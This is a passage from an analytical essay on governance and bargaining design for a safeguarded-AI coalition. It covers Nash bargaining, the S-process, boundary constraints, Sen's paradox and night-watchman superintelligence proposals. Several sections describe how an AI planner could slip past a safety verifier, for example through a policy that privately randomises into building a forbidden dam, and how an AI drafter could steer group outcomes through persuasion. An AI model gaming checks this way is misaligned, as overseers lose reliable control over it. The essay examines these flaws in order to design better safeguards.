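A 2025 study by Andrew Konya and colleagues comes closer to a bargain between hostile parties. They used online dialogues and language models with about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. That much support is impressive given the conflict, but peacebuilders already want an agreement, and the governments involved would be much harder to satisfy.

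All three methods produce statements that people endorse, but the solver needs a measure of how much each stakeholder would gain from each plan. Two groups can both support a statement about clean energy and still disagree about which valley to flood for a dam. The trials also gave participants little reason to lie, because their answers did not decide anything comparable to an OAA plan. A system that drafts the group's statement could also steer the outcome, which is a serious risk given how persuasive Hackenburg and colleagues found current AI to be.

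### The S-process

In their roadmap, Kolly and Segerie name the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used to distribute money, as the model for the bargaining mechanism. Several advisers, called recommenders, study the same grant applications and state how valuable the first dollars to each applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. They then discuss and revise their figures. Funders make similar judgements about how much money to distribute on each recommender's advice. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to allocate small sums, with each recommender giving to the applicant they value most at that moment. The funders can adjust the result before paying.

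Like the OAA, the S-process collects separate valuations, allows discussion, computes a result and leaves the final decision to people. But each recommender in effect spends a share of the budget, while the OAA's stakeholders must choose one plan that affects all of them. The S-process has no disagreement point, because a recommender who dislikes the outcome loses nothing. The funders also own the money, so they don't have to justify their choice of recommenders to the public.

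The S-process can reward misreporting too. Suppose two recommenders take turns, with two grants of $10,000 each.

| Value of each successive $10,000 | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10, then 4 | 8, then 3 |
| School | 6, then 3 | 0 |
| Orchestra | 0 | 5, then 4 |

If both are honest, Recommender 1 funds the clinic and then the school, and Recommender 2 gives both grants to the orchestra, an outcome worth 16 to Recommender 1. If Recommender 1 pretends to have no interest in the clinic, Recommender 2 funds it instead, and Recommender 1 gives both grants to the school, an outcome worth 19 to Recommender 1. Such misreporting matters less among advisers who share a funder's goals and will work together again than it would among rival governments.

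### Searching for a plan that suits many parties

Even if stakeholders report their utilities honestly, the solver still has to find good plans. The 2022 design uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, which can trace the Pareto frontier by training one policy for each weighting of the stakeholders' utilities. If the weights vary in steps of one-tenth, the number of training runs grows with the number of stakeholders as follows.

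| Stakeholders | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 |

However, the solver only has to find one point on the frontier, and it can search for that point directly. It can weight each stakeholder by 1 divided by that stakeholder's current gain, train the policy that does best under those weights, mix some of it into the current plan, and repeat. In the example, the search starts from P2, where A and B each gain 4, so their weights are equal and P1 scores best. As the share of P1 grows, A's weight falls and B's rises. When P1's share reaches 60%, A gains 7 and B gains 2.8. P1 and P2 then score the same, so the search stops at the Nash solution.

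The number of runs then depends mainly on how much accuracy the coalition wants, although each run still requires an estimate of every stakeholder's utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a related simplification. In a setting with linear utilities, it turns maximising social welfare into a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

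This shortcut assumes that every training run finds the best policy for its weights. If a run misses a policy that would have helped B, B gets a worse deal, and the safety certificate doesn't show this because it covers only the prohibitions.

### What ARIA funded

In January 2024, Heitzig told a mailing list for social choice researchers that Dalrymple wanted to work with them (*ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, 2024). In October 2024, the programme opened a £3.4 million call for projects of up to 18 months. Besides bargaining methods, ARIA wanted tools for public deliberation, rules for the organisations that develop the technology, and ways to share its economic benefits. It planned to spend another £1 million later on evaluating the effects on society.

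ARIA's list of the six funded teams shows how much of the money went to matters other than bargaining.

| Project | Lead organisation |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Institute for Law & AI |
| Better formal models of society | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Governance of AI research organisations | Centre for Future Generations |
| Privacy-preserving safety verification | University of Birmingham, with CISPA in Germany |
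| Aggregating safety preferences | University of Warwick |
| Deliberative AI specifications | AI & Democracy Foundation |

The last two address this section's questions most directly. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation designs public deliberations that define formal safety specifications. Markus Brill leads the Warwick project, whose members include Heitzig, Boehmer and Paul Goldberg, who co-wrote both papers on yes-or-no answers.

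*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Brill's project, asks which options a society should rule out before anyone chooses among the rest. It gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The OAA could use a rule of this kind to decide which policies reach the solver.

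Their preferred rule for the first two reasons lets a united group of *s* people out of *n* block a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, if it disapproves of them. Out of 100 people, 10 can block about 11% of the options and 20 can block 25%. An option also needs approval from at least half the voters.

Dong and colleagues compared rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, simple majority approval allowed a response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, a veto strictly proportional to group size allowed a response that fewer than half of the people approved of. Their preferred rule made neither mistake, as its design guarantees.

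The rule has a weakness in a system where an AI writes the list of options. With five options, 20 people out of 100 can block the one they hate most. If the planner adds nine near-copies of that option, the same 20 people can block only three of the ten versions. Somebody would have to group similar options before applying the veto. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters tell the truth, and leave the effect of strategic voting to later work.

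None of these papers supplies the bargaining solution requested in the call. Choo and colleagues look for a plan everyone can accept, Teh and Goldberg minimise violations when no such plan exists, and Dong and colleagues narrow the list of options. Ammann's thesis still lists this as an open challenge, including when information about stakeholders' preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete or uncertain. Her standard for success is a specification "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Stakeholders may not know what they would endorse on reflection, so even their honest reports could be wrong.

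## Whether the constraint and the bargain fit together

Mistaken reports of what people want would do less damage if stakeholders could bargain only over plans that respect everyone's boundaries. Whether the OAA works this way depends on when the boundaries become fixed, and the sources support two answers about when that happens.

### Fixed or negotiated boundaries

If the boundaries are fixed, the prohibitions remove plans first and the stakeholders bargain over the rest. The 2022 design supports this reading because the verifier handles each policy before the solver does. Kolly and Segerie also write that the narrow policies that carry out a plan would ideally have "ambition boundedness", which means respecting the boundaries of existing entities. This supports the same reading, since the limit would apply whichever plan the stakeholders chose.

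If stakeholders negotiate the boundaries, respect for them is one of the things they trade. Kolly and Segerie expect a bargain to settle conflicts among the desiderata, most of which Dalrymple would represent as violations of Markov blankets. The bargain would therefore cover boundaries too. The planner in Dalrymple's 2022 post also searches for policies that do well on "various weightings" of the formal preferences. Weights make sense for goals that people can trade against each other, but not for a hard limit.

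The 2024 thesis is consistent with both readings. In its workflow, groups of stakeholders hold a "risk + benefit dialogue" with an AI model, which turns the results into changes to the specification. Stakeholders later make go/no-go decisions about each deployment, using the safety guarantees "to assure that benefits exceed risks in expectation". That test is harmless if it is added to a cap on risk, but if it replaced the cap, a plan with large enough benefits could pass at any level of risk. ARIA's public notice of its 2024 call lists deliberation about specifications and risk thresholds separately from bargaining solutions, which suggests that people would discuss the limits and use a bargaining solution to calculate the plan. But in the same call, ARIA also asked for bargaining methods that could handle differences in risk tolerance.

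The two readings protect different people. In the earlier example, A's favourite plan, P1, consisted mostly of power stations. Suppose one of these is a dam above a valley in a country that takes no part in the bargaining, and the worst-case probability that it bursts and floods the valley is 0.002. Negotiated boundaries protect the valley's residents only as far as A or B cares about them, whereas fixed boundaries protect them even if neither A nor B has ever thought about them, provided the world-model includes the valley.

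P1 would drop out of the bargain completely only if its value to B fell from 4 to 1. With a 0.002 chance of a flood, B would have to count the flood as a loss of 1,500 units, which is 300 times the most B could gain from any of the plans. If B counted it as a loss of 500 units, P1 would still have a 27% chance.

Negotiating over the cap doesn't protect the valley either. If A and B bargain over the cap and the plan together, they will choose the same lottery as before and set the cap high enough to allow it. The cap restricts them only if they agree to it before they know which plans it will exclude, or if other people set it. Stakeholders in the OAA would not know this at first, because planning begins only after they have written the desiderata. By the second round, however, A would know which number had ruled out the dam.

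Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that red-teaming would catch harmful desiderata, but they call the approach's overall robustness uncertain. Their hope is reasonable for extinction, which threatens the stakeholders too, but much less so for a flood that would harm only other people.

### People at the table and people outside the room

The case for combining a constraint with a bargain is that each covers a gap in the other. The disagreement point guarantees every party at least its fallback but doesn't protect anyone who isn't a party, while boundaries can protect everybody in the world-model. Boundaries don't determine how A and B should share the benefits of a plan, so that is left to the bargain.

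Dalrymple made a similar argument about humanity as a whole. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his claim from August 2023 that humans "cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence values handshake". A values handshake is an agreement between superintelligent systems about which values to pursue. He proposed instead to keep such systems in a box and extract only plans for bounded tasks that verifiably respect people's natural boundaries. People would then be safe even if no AI valued them for their own sake. The valley's residents also need protection that doesn't depend on their power to negotiate.

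Critch's view of boundaries also supports fixing them before the stakeholders bargain. He treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and deliberately avoided writing that humans "prefer" a boundary to be respected. A limit that holds only because the stakeholders want it is just another preference. But people still have to draw most boundaries, rank them by severity and choose a tolerance, so some negotiation has to happen before the boundaries are fixed. For example, a wider group, including people outside the coalition, could settle the specification for several years, and the stakeholders could then bargain over plans without being able to reopen it.

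Boundaries might also identify the players, as Dalrymple suggested in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. A cooperative game needs a list of players, the actions open to each, and what each group of players could achieve together. Critch's definition could supply the first two. Every bounded system that makes decisions would be a player, and its active boundary would contain its actions. Without such a list, an AI might treat the valley's residents as "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in a video game, and plan around them as it plans around the river. If each human boundary marks a player, the AI has to treat the residents as people who can make agreements.

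His interlocutor pointed out that other agents are sovereign from an observer's point of view only while the observer lacks information about their internal state. With a detailed brain scan, the abstraction "falls apart". In Critch's terms, a continuous scan is exfiltration, because the AI's next state depends directly on the person's thoughts. A search for systems with low leakage could therefore fail to identify a person just when the AI has intruded on them most. The coalition would have to settle the list of players beforehand and keep people on it no matter how predictable they become.

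Institutions make the list of stakeholders harder to write. If every bounded system had a seat, someone in B who belongs to a firm, a town and a state would count four times, once as an individual and once through each institution. B could also gain by dividing itself into more agencies, just as it gained from splitting into two states. Using boundaries to identify the stakeholders would be circular, because the stakeholders approve the world-model that contains those boundaries. The founding group therefore has to be chosen some other way. Boundaries are more useful for checking whom that group has left out, such as the valley's residents, who would appear in the world-model as decision-makers without a seat.

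### The bargain with one plan excluded

Suppose the worst-case probability of a boundary violation is 0.002 for P1, 0.00005 for P2 and 0.00008 for P3, and the tolerance is 0.0001. P1 exceeds the tolerance, so the cap excludes it. P2 has a larger Nash product than P3 (16 against 5), and mixing in any chance of P3 lowers the product, so the solver chooses P2 with certainty.

Without the cap, P1 had a 60% chance. The cap therefore lowers A's expected utility from 9 to 6 and raises B's from 4.8 to 6, even though its purpose was to protect the valley. B has a reason to argue for a strict cap whether or not it cares about floods, and A has a reason to dispute the model of the dam, so the reviewers of the world-model should expect lobbying from both.

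The result changes if the cap applies only to the lottery as a whole. With probability *p* of P1 and 1 − *p* of P2, the limit is

0.002*p* + 0.00005(1 − *p*) ≤ 0.0001,

which allows *p* to be as high as 2.6%. The Nash product is still rising at that point, so the solver uses the whole allowance.

| How the cap applies | Chance of P1, otherwise P2 | A's utility | B's utility | Overall risk of a violation |
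|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60% | 9 | 4.8 | 0.00122 |
| To each plan | 0% | 6 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| To the lottery as a whole | 2.6% | 6.13 | 5.95 | 0.0001 |
| To each plan, with valid consent from everyone at risk from P1 | 60% | 9 | 4.8 | 0.00122, all but 0.00002 of it from P1 |

Capping the whole lottery is defensible because, before the draw, the valley's residents face no more risk than they would from a single plan that just passes, and the verifier already averages over other kinds of chance, such as which components fail. The lottery differs in that the coalition can still stop after the draw. If P1 comes up and the coalition goes ahead, it will knowingly be building a dam 20 times more dangerous than its own limit allows. If the lottery is repeated, P1 is more likely than not to come up at least once in 27 rounds.

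The cap should therefore hold after every random draw that the system itself makes. Dalrymple's demand that a guarantee hold for every plausible starting condition has the same effect if the result of the draw counts as a starting condition. Checking each policy separately isn't enough, because a policy in the OAA can choose its actions at random. A planner could submit one policy that privately draws a number and builds the dam 2.6% of the time. To catch this, the verifier has to check that, for every possible result *r* of the policy's own draws,

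max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(*B* | π, *r*) ≤ ε,

where *B* is the boundary violation.

If everyone at risk from the dam gives valid consent, the flood risk no longer counts against P1, and the full 60% chance can be restored. A gains 3 units from that consent and could afford to pay the residents for it. B loses 1.2 units and might encourage them to refuse. The residents still have no seat in the bargaining, but they can sell their consent, and nobody can impose the dam on them if the offer is too low. The constraint and the bargain work well together in this case because the boundary gives outsiders bargaining power. However, it also gives every resident a veto, which creates a hold-out problem.

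### Sen's paradox

Protecting individual rights can conflict with giving people what they all want. The economist Amartya Sen proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He started from three premises:

- A method of social choice should work whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. This is the Pareto principle.
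- At least two people should each have a private matter, a pair of options between which their own preference decides for society.

Sen showed that no method that always finds a best option can satisfy all three. In his example, a prude and his less inhibited neighbour have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would get even more enjoyment from making the prude read it.

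The same pattern could arise in the OAA if an AI could inspect the laboratories of one of two states, East or West.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | No inspection | Inspect East | Inspect West |
| West | Inspect East | Inspect West | No inspection |

If each state controls its own border, no inspection ranks above inspecting East because East prefers it, and inspecting West ranks above no inspection because West prefers it. Both states prefer inspecting East to inspecting West. These three rankings form a cycle, so every option ranks below another.

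A bargaining solver breaks the circle by overriding one party's right. Suppose each state values its best, middle and worst options at 3, 2 and 1, and both get 0 if talks break down. The Nash products are then 6 for inspecting East, 3 for no inspection and 2 for inspecting West. If the boundaries are negotiated, the solver selects inspecting East, against East's wishes, because that option has the highest product.

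Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights don't rank options. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. Here East closes its border and West opens its own, so the AI inspects West. There is no contradiction, but both states would have preferred the AI to inspect East.

Fixed boundaries in the OAA follow Nozick's approach and share its drawback. The solver's Pareto-optimal policy is optimal only among the plans that passed the safety check. If a forbidden plan were worth 7 to A and 6.5 to B, both would prefer it to P2, but neither could have it. This isn't a defect when the danger falls on outsiders, because they would be worse off under the forbidden plan. Sen's conflict arises only when the people the boundary protects also want it crossed.

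Allan Gibbard dealt with that situation in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) by making rights waivable. Under his rule, a person's claim lapses if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome they like no better than the one the claim would have prevented. If East refuses inspection, the AI inspects West, which East likes even less than being inspected itself, so East waives its right and admits the inspectors. West waives nothing, since its worst outcome is that no one is inspected. Gibbard proved that waivable rights of this kind never conflict with the Pareto principle.

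The consent waiver serves the same purpose in the OAA, but it requires East to actually agree. Under Gibbard's rule, a planner could infer who waives what from people's preferences without asking anybody, which would carry all the dangers of hypothetical consent. East can still be misled into agreeing, however. If West falsely claims that it would admit inspectors, East may open its border to prevent inspections that were never going to happen. Lying about preferences can then remove a safety constraint as well as change how the parties share the gains.

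In 1976 Sen suggested another solution, discounting some preferences about other people's private affairs. Someone who respects others' rights might not want such preferences to count. Elicitors could apply this by ignoring what East wants for West's laboratories and what West wants for East's. They could also ignore Gregg and Jeff's wish for an AI to punish heretics. But the main purpose of a coalition formed to end the acute risk period is to satisfy a preference about what happens inside other people's laboratories.

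### A dangerous AI project behind a border

Critch's examples of boundaries include a national border and the firewall around a local network. A data centre in another state is behind both. If a state outside the coalition were training an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the training would not yet have crossed anyone else's boundary, but the coalition's system would have to cross that state's boundary to stop it by force.

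The do-nothing baseline might permit the shutdown. If the project would have killed everyone, its staff would be dead in the do-nothing run and could not count as victims of a shutdown. But in the other 90% of cases they would have kept a working data centre. If losing it counts as harm, the probability of a victim is 0.9, against a tolerance of 0.0001. The constraint would then permit the shutdown only if the catastrophe were at least 99.99% certain in every model in the credal set, and few people would want to wait for that much evidence. The specification could count only bodily harm, which would permit sabotage that injures no one. But it would then also permit intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, and a rule strong enough to protect Hugging Face's servers would also protect the dangerous project's.

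Dalrymple's "night watchman" doesn't settle this. In 2022 he placed it after the acute risk period, when it would make it safe for everyone to have their own AI by preventing war. That describes how the world might stay safe, but not how the watchman would deal with an existing rival. In February 2023 he wrote that a night watchman able to "credibly threaten force is necessary", though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". Aggressors would then be protected too, so the watchman could stop an army at the frontier but not bomb the factory that made its tanks. With an AI project, there may be no chance to stop it at the frontier, because a system that copies itself abroad may be impossible to recall.

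A threat of force is also hard to reconcile with a cap on violations. A threat that works never crosses the target's boundary. But if the watchman threatens to disable the data centre and means it, and the state has a 1% chance of defying it, the probability of a violation is 0.01, or 100 times the tolerance. A bluff would satisfy the cap, but stakeholders can read the OAA's specification. A state that read it would know that the watchman could never act, and would ignore the threat.

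One response is to turn the constraint into a goal. Nozick warned against this "utilitarianism of rights", in which society minimises the total number of rights violations even if it must commit some itself. His side constraints forbid an agent from violating rights, even to prevent worse violations by others. A commenter on the compilation of writing about boundaries wondered whether the theory needed to "minimize net boundary violations" in hard cases, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. That goal would make it easy to justify breaking into the data centre, or flooding the valley if the dam's electricity saved more lives elsewhere.

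Dalrymple's 2022 night watchman maximises a score based on the worst-off citizen, so it could violate one boundary to prevent a worse violation of another. But the formula in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis limits the harm that the AI itself causes.

### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman made a similar proposal in July 2025 in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He developed the idea independently and later learned that Drexler and Dalrymple had discussed something very similar in 2022. Neyman assumes that people already know how to align AI, and asks what an aligned system should do when powers such as the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence.

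He answers that the watchman should keep the peace between states and leave individual murders to the police. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also audit or block training runs that might produce a rival superintelligence, so unlike Dalrymple's version, it has an explicit duty to interfere with dangerous projects. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

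The major powers would negotiate the watchman's duties before anyone built it. Neyman accepts that this might require an exception allowing China to invade Taiwan, which he calls sad but perhaps necessary. The boundaries here are negotiated without the people who lose their protection. He compares the process to the drafting of the US Constitution, including the compromise over the slave trade, which prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The enslaved had no say in that compromise. One of his suggestions for ambiguous cases is a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, which would again leave out the weak.

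Even a precise list of duties would leave room for argument. A commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if an ethnic group facing genocide tried to secede. Another doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort.

Enforcing a boundary can also change the bargain. As one commenter noted, the possibility of war shapes negotiations even when nobody fights, so the parties need a new last resort if war is banned. If the ban improved B's fallback, A would get less from this bargain and from every later one. Militarily strong states may therefore resist a rule against invasion even if they have no plans to invade.

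If the parties agree to inspections, no one has to cross a border by force. In a footnote to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple suggests that parties who distrust each other could check certificates using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. These proofs require substantial computing power, though the amount is falling. A commenter on Neyman's proposal suggested AI inspectors that report only on dangerous weapons and then have their memories wiped, which no human inspector could do. Another commenter replied that people would distrust the stated purpose by default and that later governments might extend the searches to other things.

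Whether states would agree depends partly on how good the alternative to racing is. The model in Dalrymple's revised thesis compares two safe paths. One seems to need 30 years and to be worth 3% of unconstrained AI's profits, and the players don't want to cooperate on it. The other seems to need 13 years and to be worth 6%, which makes the game a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do. Cooperation then depends on trust, which a single state could destroy if the others suspected it of running a secret project, since certificates don't cover undeclared projects.

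The most promising basis for an exception is Nozick's principle that people put at a disadvantage by a ban on a risky activity should be compensated. The coalition could ban dangerous training runs and use some of the gains from its bargain to compensate those the ban disadvantages. However, somebody would have to decide how dangerous a run must be to be banned, and the state running it would have no say. The OAA's constraint and bargain fit together well for building dams, but ending the acute risk period against a determined holdout would require an explicit exception to the specification's boundaries, which the coalition would probably have to negotiate.

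### When no plan passes

A specification that includes duties, such as supplying water, can be impossible to meet. If two villages of equal size each need 50 litres per person, and their shared river can supply an average of only 40 litres per person, every plan, including doing nothing, violates the specification.

Suppose the tolerance for P1, P2 and P3 were 0.00004, so that none of them passed. The 2022 post gives no rule for this situation, and the choice of rule affects how the parties behave beforehand.

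| Rule if nothing passes | Result | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the talks | Disagreement point | 2 | 2 |
| Choose the plan with the lowest risk | P2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bargain without the cap | 60% chance of P1, otherwise P2 | 9 | 4.8 |

Under the last rule, A gains by demanding a tolerance so strict that nobody can meet it, because its dam can then be bargained over again. Choosing the lowest-risk plan removes that incentive but makes the hard cap merely advisory. Abandoning the talks keeps the cap binding and matches Dalrymple's hope that a failed attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". But here failure returns everybody to the race, which has its own dangers.

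The parties can sometimes avoid this choice by reducing their uncertainty. P1's risk of 0.002 may come from a single model in the credal set, in which the rock under the dam is weak. A geological survey might rule that model out and bring P1 below the cap. A would have a good reason to pay for the survey, but also a reason to persuade the reviewers to delete the model without a survey.

The parties may also fail to agree on a safe plan when one exists. If A is far ahead in the race and its fallback is worth 7, the uncapped bargain chooses P1 with certainty, which gives A 11 and B 4. With the cap, the best remaining plan gives A only 6, so A leaves. The OAA then no longer protects the valley, and A may build the dam anyway. A stricter constraint can therefore leave outsiders worse off if it drives away the party most able to harm them. This is a reason to compensate A in some other way, but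 compensating A would also reward it for being dangerous.

### Comparisons that disagree

At three stages, the OAA compares a plan with what would happen otherwise. The safety check uses a world in which the AI does nothing, the bargain uses the disagreement point, and the final review uses the status-quo trajectory. The design doesn't require these baselines to be the same. The three comparisons could give different results for P1 if A would build the dam without the AI's help.

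| Stage | What happens without P1 | Verdict on P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check | The AI is idle and A builds the same dam itself | Causes no extra victims |
| Bargain, measured from the race | A and B get 2 each | Better for both |
| Bargain, measured from a world without superintelligence | A gets 4 and B gets 5 | Worse for B |
| Final review | The race continues, and A builds its dam | An improvement |

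The valley's residents would probably compare P1 with today, when there is no dam. None of the stages does so.

The first row also gives A a way around the cap. P1 failed earlier because the flood would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. If A commits to building an identical dam in any case, the same storms destroy that dam in the do-nothing run, and the harm to the victims is no longer attributed to the AI. Threats can therefore weaken the safety constraint, just as they shift the disagreement point. A forecast made before the talks would help with both problems.

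The baselines can differ more after the first deployment. Once an AI runs the electricity grid, doing nothing means a blackout, whereas the status quo is a working grid. If the policy lapses when the parties fail to renew it, the disagreement point is also a blackout. Suppose a blackout is worth 0 to A and 3 to B, which has its own generators. The chance of P1 under the Nash bargain then drops to 15%, and B's expected utility rises from 4.8 to 5.7 simply because A has come to depend on the AI.

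Using a backup controller as the baseline at all three stages, not only for harm, would remove much of the inconsistency. Stakeholders could agree on the controller before each deployment, then measure harms, gains and progress against what would happen if it took over. Nobody could then benefit from the threat of a blackout. In the first round, however, no backup controller exists, and whatever baseline the coalition adopts, a leading state will compare any deal with its chances in the race.
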